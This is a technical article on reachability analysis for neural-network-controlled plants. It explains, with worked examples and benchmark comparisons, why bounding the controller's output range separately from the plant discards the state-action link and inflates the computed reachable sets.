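# Loss of the link between state and action in reachability analysis of neural network controllers

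## What does it mean to bound the behaviour of a plant run by a neural network?

Reachability analysis is a family of methods for computing which states a moving system could enter, given a range of starting points. Engineers use it to prove safety, because if the computed set contains no dangerous state, no run from those starting points can enter one. Researchers have studied it for conventional controllers for decades, and around 2018 they began to apply it to systems controlled by neural networks. The simplest way of doing so discards the information about which action the network outputs in each state. The computed set still contains every state that can occur, but it may also include many unreachable ones.

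### The plant, the controller and the loop

The plant is the physical system under control, such as a car, a motor or an aircraft. Its state $x$ is a list of numbers that, together with an action $u$, determines what the plant does next. In discrete time, a difference equation gives the next state, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$. In continuous time, a differential equation, $\dot{x} = f(x, u)$, gives the rate at which the state changes.

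*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of an adaptive cruise control system, in which one car follows another in the same lane. The state is the position, speed and acceleration of each car, six numbers in all. The action is an acceleration command to the car behind. The driver in front brakes suddenly, and for the next five seconds the car behind must keep a distance of at least 10 metres plus however far it would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed.

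A neural controller $u = \pi(x)$ chooses the action. In this literature it is nearly always a feedforward network, which computes its output layer by layer with no memory of earlier inputs. Each neuron takes the numbers $v_j$ from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight $w_j$, adds the products and a constant $b$ (the bias), and applies a fixed activation function $\phi$:

$$\phi\Big(\sum_j w_j v_j + b\Big)$$

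Most controllers use ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activation functions. ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(0, z)$, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The sigmoid, or logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number into the range between 0 and 1, and tanh does the same between −1 and 1. Once training has fixed the weights and biases, the network is an ordinary mathematical function, though its formula is long. The cruise controller has five layers of 20 ReLU neurons each.

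The network does not act continuously. It reads the state at regular instants, computes an action, and the plant receives that same action until the next reading. The period between readings is the control step, 0.1 seconds for the cruise controller. Plant and controller together, each feeding the other, form the closed loop. For a discrete-time plant, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the whole loop as a single map:

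$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t)) =: g(x_t)$$

The state enters this formula twice, once directly and once through the controller.

### Reachable sets and safety proofs

A safety question rarely concerns one starting state. Sensors have errors, and a designer wants a guarantee for a whole range of conditions, so the analysis begins from an initial set $X_0$. In the cruise control problem the front car starts somewhere between positions 90 and 92, the car behind has a speed between 30 and 30.5 metres per second, and so on. The reachable set $R_t$ contains all the states the closed loop can be in at time $t$ after starting in $X_0$. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, define it by a recursion, which without noise amounts to

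$$R_0 = X_0, \qquad R_{t+1} = \{\, f(x, \pi(x)) : x \in R_t \,\}.$$

*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues) points out that simulation cannot support a statement like "no trajectory from this set hits the obstacle". Simulation samples finitely many starting states, and the initial set holds infinitely many. Exact computation is not available in general either, because whether a neural-controlled system can reach a given state is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly for every such system. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) derives this from the same result for a simple kind of counting machine.

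The remaining option is over-approximation, which means computing a set that provably contains the true set of reachable states. A method is sound if it never misses a state that can occur. The computed set is tighter when it extends less beyond the true one.

Soundness lets the analysis prove that a system is safe, but not that it is unsafe. If the computed set stays clear of the unsafe region, so does the true set inside it, and the system is safe over the period analysed. If the computed set touches the unsafe region, either a real trajectory goes there or only the excess does, and which of these is true cannot be determined from the computed set alone. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Johnson, 2018) therefore describes a verification algorithm that can return "safe" or "uncertain", but not "unsafe".

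*Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2018) shows this in an example with two state variables. The plant alternates between two linear rules and has a small ReLU controller, and a square of the state space is marked as unsafe. The computed set missed the square over the first five steps, which proved safety for those steps, but overlapped it over ten. None of 400 simulated trajectories entered the square, but because of the overlap the verdict had to be "uncertain".

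NNV, Tran and colleagues' software, falls back on simulation in such cases. In the cruise control study, it ran 1,000 simulations from random starting states whenever the over-approximate set showed a possible violation. If any run breaks the safety rule, the system is proven unsafe; otherwise the answer stays "unknown".

Excess causes the same problem when the plant is required to reach a goal. Everett and colleagues require the final reachable set to lie entirely inside a goal set, and a computed set that is too large will extend outside it even if every real trajectory ends inside. The excess also carries over from one step to the next, because each computed set is the starting set for the following step.

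### Boxes and interval arithmetic

A computer needs a finite description of a set. The simplest is a box, which gives one interval for each coordinate: the position lies between these two numbers, the speed between those two. Interval arithmetic is the set of rules for calculating with such intervals. To add two intervals, add the lower ends and add the upper ends:

$$[1, 2] + [-3, 1] = [-2, 3]$$

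To multiply them, form all four products of the ends and keep the smallest and the largest. Here the products are −3, 1, −6 and 2, so

$$[1, 2] \times [-3, 1] = [-6, 2].$$

Each result covers every way of picking one number from each interval, regardless of any connection between the two numbers.

Xiang and Johnson use the same rules to pass a box through a neural network one layer at a time. For each neuron, multiplying an input interval by a positive weight keeps its ends in order, while a negative weight swaps them. Adding these products and the bias gives an interval for the input to the activation function. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease as their input grows, so applying the function to the two ends gives the neuron's output interval. An activation that rises and then falls, such as the Gaussian $e^{-z^2}$, also needs a check for a peak inside the interval. The output intervals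 of all the neurons in a layer form the input box for the next layer.

Li and colleagues introduce their tool with a toy function, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1) + 3$. Suppose this function is a controller and the state $x$ lies in $[0, 1]$. Doubling gives $[0, 2]$, subtracting 1 gives $[-1, 1]$, ReLU gives $[0, 1]$, and adding 3 gives $[3, 4]$. The interval $[3, 4]$ is an output range, a set that contains every action the controller can produce over the given states. Here it is exact. In a real network, many neurons share the same inputs, so the interval rules usually give a range wider than the true one.

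### The separate analysis

An output range gives an obvious way to advance the closed loop by one control step. Let $X_t$ be the current computed set of states.

1. Find an output range $U_t$ that contains $\pi(x)$ for every $x$ in $X_t$.
2. Find a set $X_{t+1}$ that contains $f(x, u)$ for every $x$ in $X_t$ and every $u$ in $U_t$.

The procedure then repeats from $X_{t+1}$. This is the separate analysis, which bounds the controller first and then bounds the plant as if any state could occur with any action in the range.

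For a continuous-time plant, the second line takes more work. The state keeps moving between readings, so the analysis has to cover the whole control step to catch a collision that could happen partway through. Huang and colleagues describe the usual approach, which adds the action to the state as an extra variable with a derivative of zero. A reachability tool for differential equations then computes a chain of sets, or flowpipes, that cover the enlarged system at every moment of the step.

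The recipe is sound as long as each of its two lines is sound, whatever method each uses. For any state $x$ in $X_t$, the true action $\pi(x)$ lies in $U_t$ by the first line. The second line covers every pair of a state in $X_t$ and an action in $U_t$, including $x$ and $\pi(x)$, so $X_{t+1}$ contains the true next state. This holds at every step, so the computed sets contain the true reachable sets for as long as the analysis runs.

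That largely explains why this design came first. By 2018, Reluplex, Sherlock and ReluVal could prove bounds on a network's outputs over a region of inputs, and SpaceEx, Flow* and CORA could compute reachable sets for plants with known equations. But the network tools were not designed for closed loops, and the plant tools, as Everett and colleagues note, did not account for neural controllers. The design filled this gap by combining the two kinds of tool.

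Wang and colleagues call the result a "straightforward combination". They credit it with requiring no new technique, being correct if its parts are correct, and using well-engineered software that often performs well on simple cases. Xiang and Johnson explained that they developed no new method for the plant because an extensive literature already offered several. They treated the controller's output set as the key problem.

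### Early examples

The February 2018 work of Xiang and colleagues on piecewise linear plants is among the earliest. It computes the output set of a ReLU controller exactly, as a union of polytopes (regions with flat faces), then computes the next state set from the current state set and the controller's output set. Xiang and colleagues call the basic algorithm exact, but it is exact only if it also tracks which states produced which outputs, and a procedure that takes the two sets as separate inputs cannot do this. The number of polytopes grows quickly with time, so in the numerical example they replaced the union at each step with its convex hull, the smallest convex region containing it, which gives an over-approximation.

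In May 2018 Xiang and Johnson published an explicit algorithm for analysing the network and the plant separately, for general activation functions. It alternates between two routines. The first cuts the network's input region into small boxes and bounds the network's output. The second passes the resulting action set and the current state set to a reachability tool for the plant. Their demonstration used a linear plant with two state variables, $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$, and a controller with five hidden neurons. The computed next set was $A X_t + B U_t$, which contains every sum of a point in $A X_t$ and a point in $B U_t$. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020) later used a simulation-guided method to bound the network in the same kind of closed-loop check.

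Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, present the separation as an advantage. Because their method analyses the network and the plant individually, it works with any network architecture and any existing network verifier. They divide the state space into cells, use a verifier to find which actions the network could choose somewhere in each cell, and then assume that it could choose any of those actions from any point in the cell. They tested the method on aircraft collision avoidance and on the mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one of them. With cells that were too coarse, the excess in the computed sets would block the mountain car proof by showing the car stuck on the hillside. They needed 341,523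 cells to complete the proof.

NNV is the best-known tool of this kind, though it works this way only when the plant is nonlinear. It then bounds the network with star sets and uses CORA, which relies on zonotopes, to bound the plant. (A star set is a centre point plus a combination of fixed directions, with linear constraints on the coefficients; a zonotope is the special case in which each coefficient has its own interval.) Huang and colleagues describe this combination as output-range analysis joined to a plant tool, and object that it cannot track how states depend on one another around the loop. The objection does not apply when the plant is linear. Tran and colleagues explain that their star sets then express the state and the action through the same variables, which preserves the relationship between them. NNV is still being developed, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural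 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes neural network control systems among the problems it handles.

More recent tools also divide the work. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) classes two of them, immrax and CROWN-Reach, as "compositional" because they analyse the network and the dynamics separately, which lets them handle large networks better. The link between state and action is lost when the network verifier passes the plant tool only a range of actions, not because the two analyses are separate. The verifier can keep the link by passing a bound that varies with the state.

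The recipe is sound, but it includes pairs of state and action that never occur. The toy controller outputs 3 at state 0 and 4 at state 1. The output range $[3, 4]$ is correct, but the second line of the recipe also applies action 4 at state 0 and action 3 at state 1. Everett and colleagues make the same criticism more generally, noting that, apart from pathological cases, a controller does not apply both of its extreme actions at every state.

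## Why does bounding the controller's output separately enlarge the reachable set?

The excess comes from a basic limitation of interval arithmetic, one that already shows in the expression $x - x$. Suppose $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$. The expression equals zero whatever $x$ is. To subtract one interval from another, the rules take the lower end of the first minus the upper end of the second, then the upper end of the first minus the lower end of the second, so

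$$[-1, 1] - [-1, 1] = [-2, 2].$$

That would be the right answer for two unrelated numbers, each between −1 and 1. Here the two numbers are the same, but an interval records only the ends of a range, so the calculation cannot use that fact. Numerical analysts call this the dependency problem. It can arise whenever a variable appears more than once in a formula.

Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, uses the name cancellation for the case in which the terms of a sum are large but the result is small. Interval arithmetic adds the widths of the terms even when the terms themselves cancel. One of his examples is

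$$\frac{1}{1+x} + \frac{1}{1-x} - \frac{2}{1-x^2},$$

which is zero for every $x$ between −1 and 1. Evaluated by the interval rules, it gives an interval whose width grows in proportion to the width of the input.

We can avoid the overestimate for $x - x$ by simplifying the formula before substituting intervals, but this is rarely possible with a neural controller. The state appears twice in the closed loop $f(x, \pi(x))$, and because it feeds every neuron in the network's first layer, there is generally no short formula in which it appears only once. Bounding the controller's output separately treats the two appearances as unrelated.

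### The graph and the product

A plant with one state variable and a controller with one ReLU neuron is enough to show the effect:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t), \qquad x_0 \in [-1, 1].$$

This is the running example for the methods in later sections. The controller cancels a positive state and leaves a negative one unchanged. For example, it applies −0.6 at a state of 0.6, which makes the next state 0, and it applies 0 at −0.6, so the state stays there. The true set of next states is therefore $[-1, 0]$.

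The separate analysis first finds the output range, which is $[-1, 0]$, and then adds it to the set of states:

$$[-1, 1] + [-1, 0] = [-2, 1].$$

The computed interval, [−2, 1], is three times as wide as the true set. The lower end, −2, comes from combining state −1 with action −1, which the controller applies only at state 1. The upper end, 1, comes from combining state 1 with action 0, which the controller applies only at states of zero or below. The output range is exact, so none of the excess width comes from loose bounds on the network.

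A drawing with the state on the horizontal axis and the action on the vertical axis makes the error visible. The pairs that can occur form the graph of the controller,

$$G = \{\, (x, \pi(x)) : x \in X \,\},$$

which in this example is a line with one bend. The separate analysis replaces the graph with the product $X \times U$, which contains every pairing of a state in $X$ with an action in $U$. Here that is a rectangle two units wide and one unit high, with the bent line inside it. The true next set is the result of applying the plant's equation $f$ to the points of $G$, and the computed set is the result of applying it to the whole rectangle.

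The same replacement happens with continuous-time plants, where the action becomes an extra state variable. Each step should start from the controller's graph over the state set, but the separate analysis starts it from the product of the state set and the action bounds. The plant tool therefore includes trajectories from state-action pairs that never occur, however accurately it follows the differential equation.

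The overestimate grows with each step. In the running example, the true reachable set stays at $[-1, 0]$, but the separate analysis gives $[-3, 1]$ after two steps and $[-11, 1]$ after ten, because at every step it applies the action −1 to the lowest state in the set. If states below −1.5 were unsafe, the analysis would return "uncertain" from the first step onwards, even though the system's state never falls below −1.

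### The controller as an adversary

*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) describes the separate analysis as treating neural controllers "as adversaries". The product $X \times U$ treats the action as a disturbance that an opponent could set anywhere in $U$ after seeing the state, rather than as the controller's response to that state. A safety proof from the separate analysis must therefore hold against any action the opponent could choose. This guarantee is stronger than necessary, and for many safe systems it is false, so the proof fails.

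Their illustration uses a linear plant with two state variables and a linear controller that acts continuously:

$$\dot{x}_1 = -2x_1 + x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_1 - 2x_2 + u, \qquad u = -3x_1 - 3x_2.$$

The plant returns to the origin by itself, and the controller makes it return faster. The task is to find a box around the origin that no trajectory can leave. Let the box reach from $-\xi_1$ to $\xi_1$ in the first coordinate and from $-\xi_2$ to $\xi_2$ in the second, and consider the state $(0, \xi_2)$ in the middle of its top edge. The controller applies $-3\xi_2$ there, which pushes the state back into the box. But the output range also contains $+3\xi_2$, the action for the middle of the bottom edge. If the opponent applies that action at the top edge, then

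$$\dot{x}_2 = -2\xi_2 + 3\xi_2 = \xi_2 > 0,$$

and the state leaves. The argument works for boxes of every size and shape, so the separate analysis finds none that holds the state.

If the formula for $u$ stays in the equation, the second line becomes $\dot{x}_2 = -2x_1 - 5x_2$, and Jafarpour and colleagues show that the state stays in any box it starts in with $\xi_1/\xi_2$ between 1/2 and 5/2. With no controller ($u = 0$), the same edge-by-edge test succeeds for every ratio between 1/2 and 2. The separate analysis can therefore prove that the plant stays in a box when the controller is off, but not when a helpful controller is switched on.

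### Feedback that opposes the plant

The size of the loss is easy to calculate for a plant with one state variable and a linear controller:

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t, \qquad u_t = -k x_t, \qquad |x_t| \le r.$$

Here $a$ determines how the state changes without any action, $b$ scales the effect of the action, and $k$ is the controller's gain, or how strongly it reacts to the state. Substituting the controller into the plant gives $x_{t+1} = (a - bk)x_t$, so the true next set is an interval around zero with half-width $|a - bk|\,r$. Bounding $a x_t$ and $b u_t$ separately and adding the results gives a half-width of $(|a| + |bk|)\,r$.

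With $a = b = 1$, $k = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, the true half-width after one step is 0.5, and the one computed with separate bounds is 1.5. Each further step halves the true half-width, as the system settles towards zero, and multiplies the computed one by 1.5. After ten steps, the true half-width is about 0.001 and the computed one is about 57.7.

The excess depends on whether the feedback opposes the plant. If $a$ and $bk$ have the same sign, the action works against the plant's own motion, the two terms partly cancel, and the excess in half-width is

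$$(|a| + |bk|)\,r - |a - bk|\,r = 2r \min(|a|, |bk|).$$

If $a$ and $bk$ have opposite signs, the action reinforces the plant's motion, so the true half-width is also $(|a| + |bk|)\,r$ and the separate analysis is exact. With $a = b = r = 1$, different gains give the following values after one step.

| Gain $k$ | True half-width | Separate half-width | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (reinforces the plant) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
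| 0 (no control) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 (cancels the state in one step) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 (overshoots) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

A gain of 1 is the best controller for this plant because it brings every state to zero in one step, but bounding the controller's output separately gives a set of states twice as large as the starting set.

Separate analysis overestimates the reachable set most for stabilising controllers, because they work by opposing the plant. If $|a| \ge 1$, the plant does not settle by itself, and a controller can make it settle only if $bk$ has the same sign as $a$. For every such controller, the separate analysis multiplies the half-width by $|a| + |bk| > 1$ at each step, so it cannot show that the states move closer to zero, and a larger gain makes the computed set larger. The analysis can show this only when $|a| + |bk| < 1$, which requires a plant that settles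 by itself and a weak controller. With $a = 0.5$ and $bk = 0.3$, for example, the separate factor is 0.8 against a true factor of 0.2, and a proof may still succeed.

Neural controllers often have a limited output because actuators have limits, and this changes how the excess grows over many steps. If the plant has $a = 1$ and the action cannot exceed $u_{\max}$ in size, the computed half-width eventually grows by $|b|\,u_{\max}$ per step, whereas it would grow exponentially with an unlimited linear controller. If $|a| < 1$, the half-width levels off. The cap does not restore the effect of the feedback in either case.

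### The gap in any direction

For plants with several state variables, the excess differs from one direction to another. Take a linear plant $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$ with any controller $\pi$, and a vector $l$ that picks out a direction. The largest value of $l \cdot y$ over all points $y$ of a set measures how far the set extends in that direction. The separate analysis extends too far by at least

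$$\max_{x \in X} l \cdot Ax \;+\; \max_{x \in X} l \cdot B\pi(x) \;-\; \max_{x \in X} \big( l \cdot Ax + l \cdot B\pi(x) \big).$$

The first two terms give the extent of the separate set when the output range is exact, and the last term gives the extent of the true set. The maxima in the first two terms may come from different states, but in the last term the same state must be used for both parts.

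The gap is never negative, because no single state can exceed either of the separate maxima. It is zero exactly when some state attains both. This happens when the controller reinforces the plant, because it then pushes hardest where the plant already moves furthest in the direction $l$. A controller that opposes the plant pushes hardest in that direction at the opposite end of the set, so the two maxima fall at different states.

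The running example has one state variable, so there are only two directions to check. In the upward direction, the plant term $x$ has a maximum of 1, at state 1, and the action $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ has a maximum of 0, at every state of zero or below. Bounding them separately gives an upper bound of 1, but their sum never exceeds 0, so the gap is 1. In the downward direction, both terms have a minimum of $-1$, but $x$ reaches it at state $-1$ and the action reaches it at state 1. Bounding them separately gives a lower bound of $-2$, but their sum never falls below $-1$, so the gap is again 1. Together, the two gaps make $[-2, 1]$ two units longer than $[-1, 0]$.

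The formula also gives an upper limit on the gap. At the state where the plant term is largest, the controller term is at least its minimum over $X$, so the gap cannot exceed the spread of the controller term (its maximum minus its minimum over $X$). A controller whose action barely changes over $X$ therefore causes only a small gap, whatever its purpose. By the same argument, the gap cannot exceed the spread of the plant term. In the one-variable linear case, the controller and plant spreads are $2|bk|r$ and $2|a|r$. When the feedback opposes the plant, the gap is $2r\min(|a|, |bk|)$, which equals the smaller spread and is therefore the largest gap the formula allows.

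The gap is larger in real tools. If the computed output range is wider than the true one, the second term grows, and so does the gap. If the controller produces several actions, such as steering and acceleration, bounding them with a box also discards the relation between them. For a nonlinear plant, the two terms do not separate neatly, but the loss has the same source. The loss is then the maximum of $l \cdot f(x, u)$ over the product of the state and action sets, minus its maximum over the controller's graph.

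### Wrapping is a different loss

The wrapping effect is an older source of excess in reachability analysis, and it occurs even without a controller. It arises when a method encloses a rotated or curved set in a simpler shape at every step. Suppose a plant rotates its state by 45 degrees per step, and the analysis represents every set by a box with sides along the axes. A square turned by 45 degrees needs a box with sides $\sqrt{2}$ times as long. The next step rotates that larger box, including its empty corners, and encloses it again.

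Neumaier calculates the rate of this growth. If a matrix $M$ maps each state to the next, each step multiplies the half-widths of the box by $|M|$, the matrix of absolute values of the entries of $M$. In the long run, the boxes grow at each step by a factor equal to the spectral radius of $|M|$, which is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. For a rotation by an angle $\alpha$ of up to 90 degrees, this factor is $\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha$, or $\sqrt{2}$ at 45 degrees. In another of his examples, the plant doubles the state along one direction and halves it along another at each step, but the boxes grow tenfold. Nedialkov and Jackson also use eigenvalues in *A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect in Interval Methods*. They treat wrapping as a question of the interval method's numerical stability, whereas earlier work relied on geometric arguments.

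The one-variable examples above involve no wrapping at all, since an interval encloses another interval exactly. All of their excess comes from the lost link between state and action. With two state variables both losses can occur, and eigenvalues can measure each of them. Consider a mass that moves along a line. Its state is its position and speed, the action is an acceleration, and the control step is one second:

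$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K = \begin{pmatrix} -0.4 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad u = Kx.$$

The true closed loop evolves under $A + BK$. If the analysis keeps the link between state and action, it combines plant and controller before taking absolute values, so each step multiplies the box's half-widths by $|A + BK|$. Separate analysis takes absolute values first, so it multiplies them by $|A| + |B||K|$. The entries grow or stay the same in magnitude from $A + BK$ to $|A + BK|$ to $|A| + |B||K|$, and so does the spectral radius.

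| Shape of the sets | Link between state and action | Long-run factor per step | Half-widths after 1 step (position, speed) | Half-widths after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | kept | 0.45 | 1.3, 0.4 | 0.0015, 0.0013 |
| Boxes | kept | 1.0 | 1.3, 0.4 | 1.25, 0.5 |
| Exact | lost | 2.47 | 2.7, 2.4 | about 9,630 and 8,160 |
| Boxes | lost | 2.47 | 2.7, 2.4 | about 9,630 and 8,160 |

Wrapping accounts for the difference between 0.45 and 1.0. It doesn't affect the half-widths in the first step, where a box around the true set has the correct extent in each coordinate. It enlarges the set only from the second step, which starts from the corners of that box. As a result, the boxes settle at a constant size instead of shrinking almost to a point as the true set does. The lost link between state and action accounts for the rise from 1.0 to 2.47 and enlarges the set from the first step.

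The two rows with the link lost have the same half-widths because all entries of $A$ and $B$ are zero or positive, so the largest position, speed and action add to one another. The state with the greatest position and speed is in both the exactly shaped set and the box around it, so a better choice of shape would not reduce the computed range of positions or speeds in this example. For other plants, a better shape would help to some extent, and both losses would contribute to the total.

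The literature does not always make this distinction. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, tested the separate analysis by combining the network tool Sherlock with the plant tool Flow*. Their motivating example is TORA, a benchmark in which a motor turns a rotating mass:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_1 + 0.1\sin x_3, \qquad \dot{x}_3 = x_4, \qquad \dot{x}_4 = u.$$

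The controller had 300 neurons in three hidden layers and a control step of 1, and the initial box had sides of only 0.01. Combining Flow* with the controller's output range failed after two control steps because the excess had grown too large. Dutta and colleagues then replaced the range with a Taylor model of the controller, which is a polynomial in the state plus an error interval. With this model, Flow* continued past 20 steps.

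They blame the wrapping effect for the failure. However, both runs used the same tool for the plant, and the analysis succeeded after a change to the description of the controller. They conclude that the analysis has to approximate the function the network computes, because a set of its outputs is not enough. Approximating the function restores the lost link between state and action. In 2023, Wang and colleagues looked back at early results of this kind and named a different primary cause, which is that the combination ignores the interaction between controller and plant.

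Both losses can occur in TORA. Its last two equations, integrated over a control step of 1 with the action held constant, give exactly the matrices $A$ and $B$ of the moving mass above. The first two, without the small sine term, rotate the state by one radian per control step, and enclosing the rotated box in a new box would make the sides about 1.38 times as long. Growth by a factor of 1.38 or 2.47 per step would not ruin an analysis within two steps if the initial sides are 0.01. Presumably the trained network reacts much more steeply to the state than the linear controller does, which would widen the action range, or other approximation errors contributed. Describing the controller as a function of the state solved the problem in the experiment, but the experiment does not measure how much of the excess came from each cause.

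Part of the disagreement is over what "wrapping" means. Neumaier treats wrapping and cancellation as two special forms of dependence, and he defines wrapping broadly, as the overestimation that builds up through long chains of nested operations on a few variables. Ten steps of the separate analysis would fit that definition. The narrower, geometric meaning is more useful for neural controllers because it separates wrapping from the lost link between state and action, which has a different remedy. Sets that can rotate or bend with the plant reduce wrapping, but preserving the link requires a bound on the action that varies with the state, such as a pair of affine bounds or a Taylor model. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) describes it as "well-known" that directly combining network verifiers with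 reachability tools can give overly conservative sets, even when each tool is state of the art.

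## Can tighter output bounds or smaller input regions repair the separate analysis?

Engineers can try to reduce the overestimation in two ways while keeping the separate analysis. They can use a better network verifier, so that the output range contains fewer actions the controller never produces, or they can split the set of states into small cells and analyse each cell on its own. Experiments so far suggest that tighter output ranges help very little. Splitting reduces the overestimation, but the number of cells soon becomes unmanageable as state variables are added.

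### Near-exact output ranges

In the TORA test by Dutta and colleagues, the separate analysis failed after two control steps, even though its output ranges should have been close to exact. The ranges came from their tool Sherlock, which searches for the largest and smallest output of a ReLU network over a region. Sherlock combines a mixed-integer linear program, which covers the whole region, with a local search that follows the gradient.

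They then compared Sherlock's ranges with their polynomial relation between state and action on ten benchmarks, each with a small disturbance that could vary over time. The aim was to prove that every state variable stays between −2 and 2 over the whole horizon. (Benchmark 10, a model of a car, starts with a position of about 9.5, so the property as stated cannot hold there.)

| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps × length | Initial widths | Disturbance | Time with polynomial relation |
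|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 30 × 0.2 | 0.4 | ±0.01 | 6.5 s |
| 2 | 2 | 50 × 0.2 | 0.2, 0.16 | ±0.001 | 46.0 s |
| 3 | 2 | 100 × 0.1 | 0.1 | ±0.01 | 40.4 s |
| 4 | 3 | 50 × 0.2 | 0.1 | ±0.01 | 21.8 s |
| 5 | 3 | 50 × 0.2 | 0.1 | ±0.01 | 19.5 s |
| 6 | 3 | 50 × 0.2 | 0.05 | ±0.001 | 15.3 s |
| 7 | 3 | 20 × 0.5 | 0.1 | ±0.01 | 57.4 s |
| 8 | 4 | 25 × 0.2 | 0.1 | ±0.0001 | 13.1 s |
| 9 (TORA) | 4 | 20 × 1 | 0.1 | ±0.001 | 36.7 s |
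| 10 (car) | 4 | 50 × 0.2 | 0.05 and 0.01 | ±0.0001 | 1,081 s |

Flow* with Sherlock's ranges worked on none of the ten. The runs with a polynomial relation included the same disturbances, so the disturbances do not explain the failure.

The polynomial that Dutta and colleagues publish for benchmark 9 shows how much information a range discards. Over the initial box, the TORA controller stays within 0.018 of

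$$0.62 + 1.01x_1 + 0.54x_2 - 0.69x_3 - 2.1x_4,$$

apart from quadratic terms too small to matter. Each variable has an interval 0.1 wide, so this expression varies by $0.1 \times (1.01 + 0.54 + 0.69 + 2.1) \approx 0.43$ over the box. Even an exact output range must therefore be about 0.4 wide. At any single state, the polynomial confines the action to an interval 0.036 wide, less than a tenth of that.

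The coefficients also help explain why the analysis failed so soon. If we use them as the gains $K$ in the matrix $|A| + |B||K|$ and leave out the small sine term, the box eventually grows by a factor of about 3.7 per step. In the first TORA test, the initial box has sides of 0.01, and under this matrix its longest side reaches about 0.2 after two steps and about 3 after four. This growth would ruin the analysis within a handful of steps, but not quite within two, so other errors probably contributed. If we keep the relation between state and action, the same calculation gives a factor of 1.38, which comes from wrapping the rotation. These estimates are rough because the controller's slopes change as the state moves.

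### A newer verifier

Network verifiers have improved a great deal since Sherlock. In 2023, Wang and colleagues paired Flow* with alpha-beta-CROWN, a much faster verifier that can run on graphics processors, as a baseline for methods that pass on only a range. They tested this pairing on 29 combinations of plant and controller, with between 2 and 12 controller inputs, using the best settings they could find for each.

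The pairing proved none of the properties. It reached a verdict in only two of the 29 cases, where it disproved a claim that the system reaches a target. An over-approximation can disprove such a claim if it misses the target entirely. POLAR-Express, the paper's own tool, carries a polynomial relation through the loop and decided all 29 cases.

The range method was also slower, even though alpha-beta-CROWN itself is fast. On one two-variable problem, the range method ran for 230 seconds without a verdict, while POLAR-Express needed less than a second. Wang and colleagues explain that a large computed set slows the plant analysis in every later step. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the range method failed after three control steps.

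The same comparison classifies CORA and JuliaReach as range methods, and they decided 25 and 18 of the 29 cases. But that category is broader than the separate analysis. Akinwande and colleagues, for instance, count CORA among the tools that encode the network in the same kind of set as the plant and so analyze both together. The baseline's failure is therefore evidence against giving the plant tool only an interval of actions, not against every tool classified as a range method.

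The one-variable linear plant shows why a better verifier helps so little. With $a = b = 1$, $k = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, the exact output range has a half-width of 0.5. If a verifier returns 0.6 instead, the computed set of next states has a half-width of 1.6, while the true half-width is 0.5. A perfect verifier would reduce 1.6 to 1.5, which removes only 0.1 of the 1.1 excess. The remaining 1.0 comes from pairing states with actions the controller takes in other states, so tighter output bounds cannot remove it.

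### Splitting the set of states

Smaller cells do reduce the pairing error, because the states within a cell resemble one another and so do their actions. Take the same plant and cut the interval $[-1, 1]$ into $N$ equal cells, each with half-width $1/N$. For a cell centred at $c$, the separate analysis adds $c \pm 1/N$ to $-0.5c \pm 0.5/N$, which gives

$$0.5c \pm \frac{1.5}{N}.$$

The outermost cell has its centre at $1 - 1/N$, so the union of all the results has half-width

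$$0.5\Big(1 - \frac{1}{N}\Big) + \frac{1.5}{N} = 0.5 + \frac{1}{N}.$$

The true half-width is 0.5 and the excess is $1/N$. For other values of $a$, $b$ and $k$ where the feedback opposes the plant, the excess is $2r\min(|a|, |bk|)/N$, which is the excess without splitting divided by the number of cells. The excess shrinks only in proportion to cell width, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times as many cells.

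Over several steps, the result depends strongly on when the cuts are made. One option is to split only the initial set and follow each cell separately. The centres of the cells then move towards zero as they should, but each cell's half-width still grows by a factor of 1.5 per step. The alternative is to merge the results after every step and cut the merged interval into $N$ new cells.

| Cells $N$ | Half-width after 1 step | After 10 steps, initial set split once | After 10 steps, split again at every step |
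|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 28.8 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 14.4 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 5.8 | 0.0060 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.0012 |
| True value | 0.5 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |

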